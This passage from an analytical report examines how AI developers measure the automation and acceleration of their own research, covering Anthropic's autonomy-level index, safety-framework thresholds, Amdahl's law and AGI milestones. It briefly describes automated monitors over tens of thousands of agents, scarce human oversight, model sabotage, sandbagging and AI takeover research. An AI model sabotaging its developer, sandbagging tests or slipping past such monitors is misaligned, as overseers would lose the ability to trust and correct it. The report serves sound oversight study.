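The subtraction is possible because Anthropic put more than 90 per cent of the work at AL3 or above. Most of the work was therefore at AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task but a person still makes the decisions.

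Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to the company's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the codebase in September. This is compatible with the figure of 26 per cent because an engineer who tells Claude what each function should do and chooses between the results is working at AL3, even if Claude writes every line. Much of AI research also isn't coding.

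The absence of any AL5 work depends partly on how Anthropic describes that level. According to Mint, an AI system at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Epoch AI's top level is less demanding, since a system could reach it at monitoring training runs without ever choosing what to work on. The absence of AL5 work therefore doesn't mean that Claude never finishes a small job unaided.

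The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is very steep, but a cut-off can exaggerate a change. If engineers in February had to correct Claude slightly too often for a large block of work to count as AL4, a modest improvement in the model could have moved the whole block up to AL4 within a few weeks. The share at AL3 in earlier months would help to show whether this happened.

The figure is a share of tasks, and it doesn't show how much faster research is going, because the slowest step can still hold research up. Some coverage overstated what the figure shows. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

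Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, but no second reading of the index was publicly known by late November 2026. The nearest later evidence is METR's outside review of Anthropic, published on 5 November, which measured the pace of progress instead of the share of work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant. This fits the index, which puts most work at AL3 and none at AL5. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

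### How the weights change the result

To turn many ratings into one percentage, a company has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a small laboratory does only three tasks.

| Task | Rating | Weights | Weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | AL4 | 50% | 20% |
| Analysing results | AL3 | 30% | 30% |
| Choosing research questions | AL1 | 20% | 50% |
| **Share at AL4 or above** | | **50%** | **20%** |
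| **Share at AL3 or above** | | **80%** | **50%** |

The AI does the same things in both cases, but the share of work it does at AL4 or above is 50 per cent with the first weights and 20 per cent with the second. A change in the weights can therefore create a false trend. If the laboratory hired more people to write code and stopped looking for new questions, its score could rise from 20 to 50 per cent without any improvement in AI.

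Weighting tasks by the hours people currently spend on them has an odd effect, because a task counts for less the more thoroughly AI takes it over. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours a week on coding and ten on choosing questions. AI then takes the lead in coding, and the researcher needs only one hour a week to supervise it. AI now leads half of the work if tasks are weighted by the original hours, but only one hour in eleven, or about 9 per cent, if they are weighted by current hours.

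Weighting by output has the opposite fault. According to Rai, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An index based on lines of code would give coding far more weight than in 2024, even if the company had learned very little from the extra code. Ideally the weights would reflect how much each task contributes to better models. One decision about which idea to use in the next large model may matter more than a hundred experiments, but nobody knows how to measure such contributions well.

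Keeping the weights fixed helps with comparisons over time, just as statisticians use a fixed basket of goods to track prices. A company can also publish the ratings for each task so that readers can try other weights.

### Claude as the rater

An AI rater can apply the same instructions to all the messages and documents a large company produces each month, which are far more than a team of people could read. If the rater is slightly too generous every month, the level will be wrong but the trend may still be roughly right. If the company switches to a newer model between readings, it needs to rate the old records again for the trend to remain comparable.

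Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude might recognise and favour its own style, or treat a confident summary of a task as evidence that the task went well. Even small errors would matter because about 64 per cent of the work is at AL3, one level below AL4. If a rater mistook a tenth of that work for AL4, the headline figure would rise by about six percentage points.

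One check is to compare the ratings with data that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In a separate study of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read transcripts and classify what each session was for, then compared the labels with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in over 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that a model can assign simple labels accurately, but logs can't show who made the important decisions, which is what separates AL3 from AL4. To check that, people who know the projects would have to rate a sample without seeing Claude's ratings.

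The records are a further source of error. Two researchers may settle the direction of a project over lunch and write down only the result, so a rater sees no sign of the human thinking behind it. An agent usually leaves a full record of what it does, and this difference would make AI's share look larger than it is. But people also write "I ran the experiment" when an agent ran it for them, which would make the share look smaller. The index could also rise if staff begin to mention Claude more often in their messages, even if they work the same way as before.

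Anthropic also has an interest in a high figure. Rai reports that the company told investors in the stock market filing that its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development", and a high figure supports that message. It also supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down, since the case for slowing is stronger if AI is already doing much of the work. These interests don't show that the figure is wrong.

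Outsiders have few other sources. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Even a flawed index would improve on that if a company published it regularly, including when the numbers were unwelcome.

### Tasks that change as AI takes over

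A list of tasks describes how people worked when the list was written. As AI changes the work, an index based on that list can miss new tasks or keep counting old ones that no longer matter.

Anthropic has evidence of such a change. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions at the company in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Managers doubled the number of code changes they made. An index that leaves out the work of supervising AI will overstate AI's share of the total work. If the index counts supervision as a human task, handing a task to AI also adds work for a person, which partly offsets the rise in the score.

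Other tasks may disappear. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo to summarise a project's main findings. AI systems may have other ways of passing results to each other, so a system that never learned to write good memos could still automate the research. Epoch AI also warns that future systems might improve AI by methods unlike those human researchers use now. In that case, a list based on human work would miss the most important progress.

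A company could update its list every year, but then it would no longer be comparing the same things. It could reduce the problem by publishing two figures each time the list changes, one with the old list and one with the new.

### When a percentage counts as "automated"

In the August 2026 results, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI had automated depends on which level counts as "automated". The share is more than 90 per cent if the minimum is AL3, 26 per cent if it is AL4, and zero if it is AL5. Only the AL3 figure passes the halfway mark at which Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking the longer timelines. Measuring OpenAI's "significant fraction" would also require choosing a level.

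There is also no agreed percentage at any one level. Half is a natural landmark, but nothing special has to happen when a company passes it. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A laboratory could have 95 per cent of its work at AL5 and still fall short of this if the other 5 per cent were essential and people had to do it. But some of the missing tasks might be as dispensable as the memo. Epoch AI accepts that forecasters would need to know which tasks AI has to automate before progress could run away, and it notes that this might happen well before AI has automated everything.

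### Supervision and outside evaluators

A rating of AL4 assumes that a person supervises the work. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sending about 50 of them to people.

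These systems monitor for dangerous behaviour, so they don't measure how carefully staff check the quality of an agent's research. But human attention is evidently scarce. Business Today reports that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, and that by August the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. People under this pressure may start to approve results without reading them. The work would then be close to AL5 in practice, even though the record still showed a person approving it.

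Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Under the plan, they would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements, including the ones in Anthropic's September post. They could help the index most by drawing their own sample of work, interviewing the people involved, rating the work independently and publishing how often their ratings matched Claude's.

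Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down. A lower figure might then reflect new rules on how staff may use agents rather than less capable models. Anthropic would like other companies to publish similar figures, but Business Today notes that there is no standard method, so a 40 per cent figure from a competitor would not show that it had automated more than Anthropic.

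METR's November review, although a separate project, gives some idea of how much the public might learn from the evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that METR had sensitive internal data, interviews with researchers and complete independence to form its own conclusions. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, and McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The same argument could apply to the evidence behind the index, since a detailed list of the tasks Claude leads would also show competitors which tasks to hand to their own models.

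## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research: developers' risk thresholds

Anthropic's index estimates how much of the company's research AI does, but a company can hand over a large share of its work to AI without progressing much faster. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is than it would be without AI help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all include some form of it in their safety frameworks, where they set out which AI capabilities would be dangerous and what they would do about them. They worry that very fast research could produce other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

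### The thresholds in three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress showed "dramatic acceleration" that was probably due to automated research.

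Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI. The new rate must be at least twice both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused much of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

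Anthropic used to have a lower threshold as well. In March 2025 it split its standard for AI research into two levels, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress. The lower level soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Short tests of skill can't settle whether a model could do a junior researcher's whole job.

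Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the current version has no entry-level standard. It deals separately with the danger of a model sabotaging the company, and that part applies to any AI system with extensive access and some capacity for subterfuge, however good it is at research. Anthropic could no longer apply the old standard with confidence, but dropping it also removed an early warning. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

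OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research and development. The evidence for this would be either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation of model improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with the faster pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

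The High level resembles the question in OpenAI's November 2026 poll where almost all the researchers chose OpenAI's latest model over a mid-career engineer. Their answers suggest that the model had reached High or come close to it. But the question asked them to choose between two helpers, while the threshold depends on how much a model adds to their work.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) also has two levels. A model reaches the "acceleration" level when using it to develop AI has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly the same total cost.

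| Developer | Effect on the pace of progress | Ability to replace researchers | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the rate of progress | All its research scientists and engineers | Log and analyse all critical AI development; publish risk reports with outside review; pursue ambitious security projects |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
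| Google | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Any team that works on AI capabilities | Stronger security against theft of the model, strongest at the automation level; review of risks before release and high-risk internal use |

A laboratory that made progress three times as fast as before could have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would still be well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Google gives no number, so its staff would have to decide at the time what "substantially" means.

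### What happens at a threshold

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google similarly recommends exceptional security for fully automated research but says the whole field has to adopt it. Its deployment rules do not require it to stop developing a model.

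The case of GPT-6 Astra suggests that OpenAI's instruction to halt, which looks much stricter, lasts only until the company is satisfied with safeguards of its own choosing. The framework has the same rule for Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* named Astra the first model to reach that level. The company described the stronger safeguards it required and launched the model two days later.

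An online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects to this arrangement, noting that the GPT-5.5 system card lists outside evaluators for biological risks, hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but none for self-improvement. It also asks how a "superhuman research-scientist" would differ from existing systems that are superhuman at narrow tasks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, similarly criticises Google's reliance on its own judgement.

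OpenAI may soon change its wording. In May 2026 it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that date largely from 2023.

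### The bottleneck formula

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives how much faster a program will run if only part of it speeds up. It can also be applied to research.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI makes a share *p* of the work run *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. The unchanged part still takes 1 − *p*. The other part used to take *p* and now takes *p*/*s*. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the whole project runs this many times faster:

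1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half of a ten-week project five times faster, that half takes one week and the other half still takes five. The project takes six weeks, so it runs about 1.7 times faster. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if AI is 4 times faster | Whole project, if AI takes no time at all |
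|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.24 times faster | 1.35 times faster |
| 50% | 1.60 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.08 | 10 |

The first row uses the 26 per cent of research that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026. If that work had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helped with most of the other work, so the overall speedup could have been larger. If the 64 per cent or so at the next level down had also gone twice as fast, research would have taken 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 of the original time, making it about 2.4 times as fast. Both results are only illustrations, because Anthropic's levels describe who leads a task, not how much time AI saves.

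According to the formula, AI has to speed up at least half of the work to double the pace of research, and at least 80 per cent to make it five times faster. Equal increases in AI's share also have a much larger effect when that share is already high. If AI does its share instantly, raising that share from 26 to 31 per cent increases the speed-up from 1.35 to 1.45 times, but raising it from 90 to 95 per cent increases the speed-up from 10 to 20 times. Acceleration could therefore stay modest for years and then rise steeply, even if automation advanced at a steady rate.

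### What the formula leaves out

The formula needs shares of elapsed time, but most figures on AI use count tasks or hours of staff work. Suppose a project consists of two weeks of staff work and a two-week training run. If AI did all the staff work instantly, the project would still take two weeks, because the training run would be no faster. Someone who measured *p* in staff hours would get 100 per cent and predict an infinite speed-up. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays doesn't give the share of elapsed time either.

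Running more projects at once doesn't solve this if they all need the same chips. Safeguards also need computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

AI can also make the available computing power go further, so computing power is not a completely fixed limit. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was and don't apply to real training runs.

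The formula also assumes that a laboratory does the same work as before, only faster, but with AI it may do much more. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on this, so counting it as four years saved would exaggerate the acceleration. But a team that can try 50 ideas instead of five may find a good one sooner, and the formula doesn't count that benefit.

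The shares also change as people reorganise their work. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. The company then introduced an automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's own retrospective analysis, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That moves part of reviewing into the share that AI speeds up, but people still have to find the other bugs.

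Finally, the formula gives a single speed-up, but faster research could produce better AI, which could speed up research again. Suppose each step of progress would take 12 months without AI, and that AI can instantly do 50 per cent of the work for the first step, then 60, 70 and 80 per cent for the next three. The steps take 6, 4.8, 3.6 and 2.4 months, so progress accelerates. If each step also needs twice as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas have gone, the steps take 6, 9.6, 14.4 and 19.2 months.

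AI does the same share of the work in both cases, so whether progress keeps accelerating depends heavily on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which an index of automation doesn't measure. Naam thinks the feedback is still far too weak to sustain itself, which is closer to the slower case. Anthropic's condition that the trend should look likely to lead to even greater acceleration also requires judging how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find.

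### Asking the staff

One way to estimate acceleration is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which sensibly excludes extra jobs like the 800 fixes.

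Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research by METR showed that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The company also found that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if researchers did produce four times as much, AI progress might not be four times faster, since it also depends on computing power and on whether the extra work produces useful results.

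METR examined an earlier staff survey in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about this risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, a small error that matters more when there are few responses.

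METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Under the bottleneck formula, research could run five times faster if AI instantly did 80 per cent of the work and people still did the other 20 per cent. A company that asked only whether a model could replace its researchers would miss this speedup, because the correct answer would still be no. Anthropic's policy does treat acceleration as sufficient by itself to meet the threshold, so the weakness was in the report's argument and not in the threshold.

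Conversely, a model could meet the replacement criterion without doubling the pace of progress. It might be able to do everything Anthropic's researchers do, at a similar cost, while a shortage of chips kept progress from speeding up much.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field gave it stronger evidence than the survey did. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only the report's evidence. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 much more than it supports the company's method, which Anthropic would need for stronger models. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers and other indicators that would give earlier warning.

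### Testing for a doubling

Anthropic's test for doubled progress concerns AI capabilities, so staff don't have to estimate their own productivity. When the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described the threshold as compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress itself.

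The current policy illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms. Together these have the effect of nine times as much computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Doubling the overall rate of progress is harder than it sounds if AI can't speed up the supply of chips. Computing power would still grow by a factor of three in a year, so algorithms would have to become 81/3 = 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. In this example, AI would have to triple the speed of research into algorithms.

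Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is compatible with a survey in which researchers say they produce four times as much, because output can grow more than progress does. AI may still have sped up progress, since 1.8 times the normal rate would fall below the threshold.

The baseline for this kind of test is hard to measure. Anthropic compares current progress with progress without significant contributions from AI, but it has used AI tools for years and can no longer observe the latter. A direct experiment would need two similar laboratories, one of which stopped using AI, and no competitive company is likely to agree to that.

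Confirming a doubling also takes time. One unusually good model could look like a doubling, so a careful company would wait for several more models before drawing a conclusion. But if progress has doubled, a year of waiting allows two years' worth of new capabilities, at the earlier pace, to arrive. Anthropic's policy lets the company act on a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. Acting on an expected doubling allows an earlier response but relies on a forecast.

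Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. Google plans to use information about its own progress and tests of its models, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. This is reasonable, since developers are probably the first to notice when their research speeds up. But outsiders can't check the result unless the company shares its data.

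In September 2026 OpenAI called for international technical standards that would include shared measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Governments would decide whether to put the standards into law, and OpenAI did not intend them as a licensing system. In the same proposal, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Shared measurements would at least make it possible to tell whether Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of five referred to the same kind of progress.

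### A rate of self-improvement as part of AGI

The three companies use acceleration as a sign of danger. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) makes a measured rate of self-improvement part of its definition of AGI. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use.

Chojecki's scale runs from fixed automation (level 0) to full AGI (level 4). It scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including autonomy, planning, memory and economic throughput. It combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, so a low score on one quality lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary weighted average. The rate of self-improvement, written κ (kappa), is the rise in the combined score per unit of resources spent. If a system's combined score rises from 0.60 to 0.66 while it uses $3,000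 of computing power and other resources, κ is 0.02 per $1,000.

To reach level 2, a system must keep κ above zero for at least seven days in at least one field. It must also keep most of its ability for a week without human repairs when the software around it changes. To reach level 4, it must match human professionals in every group of tasks, do large projects at a competitive cost, and keep κ above a fixed threshold in several fields.

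Chojecki does not give a value for that threshold. Auditors must publish their own in advance so that they can't adjust it to fit the result. But two auditors could choose different values and disagree about whether the same system was AGI. The result also depends on prices. If the price of computing power halved, κ in the example would double to 0.04 per $1,000, even though the system had not improved.

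Because the score is capped, a system at 0.60 can improve by 0.06 but one at 0.98 can't, so κ has to fall as a system approaches a perfect score. Chojecki recognises that scores become compressed near the top and suggests also measuring growth on a stretched scale. However, the requirement for level 4 still uses the ordinary κ, so a nearly perfect system could fail it because it had little room left to improve.

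It is also hard to tell whether the system or a person caused an improvement. The basic formula divides the total rise in the score by the total cost, so it would credit the system with a change that a human engineer made. Chojecki has a better method elsewhere in the scale, which compares the system with a frozen copy. In his example, a system changes one of its own tools and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so the change gets credit for only 0.04. Testers then remove the new tool to check that the gain disappears. This works for a single change to a piece of software, but an AI company can't keep a frozen copy of itself to find out how fast its research would have gone without AI.

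Requiring self-improvement also excludes some systems that most people would call generally intelligent. A system that could do any professional's job would not qualify as AGI on this scale if its developers had stopped it from modifying itself, perhaps for safety.

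## Milestones that forecasters use in place of AGI

People can score a forecast only if its question resolves, meaning that they can eventually agree on the answer by observing what happened. "When will AGI arrive?" doesn't resolve, because two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI. Anthropic, for instance, had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate this prediction precisely enough for events to prove it false, and gave it about a 6 per cent chance. Other forecasters have stopped using the word AGI where they can, and forecast their own milestones instead.

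### Eight definitions in one survey

In their 2026 survey of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions that forecasters and AI companies use.

| Definition | What AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Most economically valuable work, at human level or above |
| High-level machine intelligence | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the best human professionals |
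| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across the main mental abilities |
| Autonomous goal-pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals in many fields, without people specifying the methods |
| Recursive self-improvement | All or nearly all of AI research and development |
| Scientific research automation | New research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment |
| Transformative AI | Change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did |

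The definitions also apply to different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into widely used products, and from measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The definition of transformative AI requires those effects, while most of the others require only that the system exist. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release.

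These differences affect decisions as well as forecast dates. In wargames held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many forecasters, needs criteria that someone can check, so its two main questions about AGI list specific tasks. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the "first general AI system", the system must pass a longer Turing test that includes images and sound, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car.

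Sarma and colleagues point out that concrete criteria like these set a narrower goal. A narrower goal is easier to reach, so the dates on such platforms are probably earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions.

### The automated coder and what comes after it

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a mathematical model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It "basically abandon[s]" the term AGI and defines more precise milestones instead.

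| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Does all of an AI project's coding, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does all of AI research and development, with research taste that matches the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one |
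| TED-AI | Matches or beats the leading human experts at almost any kind of mental work |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The automated coder and the two researcher milestones concern only AI research, while TED-AI and superintelligence concern general ability. The forecasting model converts research ability into general ability, a step its authors warn is very rough.

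According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), a company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

One reader objected that no company faces this choice. Either option might put a company out of business, so the project's two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, couldn't settle a dispute by seeing what happened. An author at the AI Futures Project accepted the criticism but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

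A company can at least ask its staff, and OpenAI came close to doing so in a November 2026 poll. The median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. For an automated coder, the answer for software engineers would have to be 100 per cent. The poll is only a rough guide because it covered whole research teams, whose members do much more than write code.

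### Taking the people away

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, applies a similar test to whole sectors of the economy. She asks how much a sector would produce without its people, and how much without its AI or other machines. The figures below are invented to illustrate her three stages.

| Stage | People and AI together | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 50 |
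| Adequacy: AI alone can make some progress | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Parity: losing the AI does more harm than losing the people | 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy: the sector would do better without people | 100 | 105 | 10 |

People and machines make each other more productive, so the loss from removing machines and the loss from removing people don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, but they would fall by 100 per cent without people, because tractors can't run a farm by themselves. Farming has therefore not reached adequacy. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow a computer down.

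Cotra's own definition of "full automation" of AI research is somewhat stricter than parity. It requires that if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent. She calls that threshold arbitrary.

The April description of the automated coder is essentially parity for coding. At parity, people may still be better at many parts of the job, and firing them could still badly hurt the project. Such an automated coder would not necessarily make human programmers useless, though the phrase "replacing the project's entire coding staff" might suggest that it would.

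In 2026, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. This would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it.

She has also proposed, in Planned Obsolescence, a much more demanding milestone called a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At the start of 2026 she thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The programmer Vitalik Buterin had used a similar working definition of AGI.

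Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI system that could maintain a power grid wouldn't count if it had no robots and people still did all the repairs. Cotra prefers to include deployment because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work quickly once they can, and anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. The milestone also matters to her research on whether AI could take over the world, because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

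This milestone is much easier to picture than "virtually all cognitive tasks", but nobody can run the test. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the work and it isn't clear whether the few people still involved are essential. A forecasting platform would need a substitute, such as a chip factory that runs for a year without human workers, and forecasters could disagree about whether the substitute was good enough.

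### From t-AGI to METR's time horizon

Richard Ngo's t-AGI replaces a single threshold for AGI with one for each length of time. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. According to AISafety.info, reviewing scientific papers is a task for a "1-month AGI". Forecasters can ask when a 1-day, 1-month or 1-year AGI will arrive, but checking the answers would require testing systems on most cognitive tasks at each length.

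METR's time horizon measures something similar for a much narrower range of work, mostly software. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is three hours.

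The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, points out that this is different from how long a model can work without supervision. A model could finish a task in 20 minutes that takes a person 12 hours. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats software tasks with results that are easy to check as a separate category, in which AI can often complete very large projects.

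METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes models with such measurements when it fits a trend.

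METR has too few long tasks to measure the time horizons of the most capable models well. When a model completes nearly every task in the test, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent lies beyond most of the data, and a small change to the fitted curve can move that estimate by many hours. New long tasks are expensive because METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have practically given up measuring horizons by 2027.

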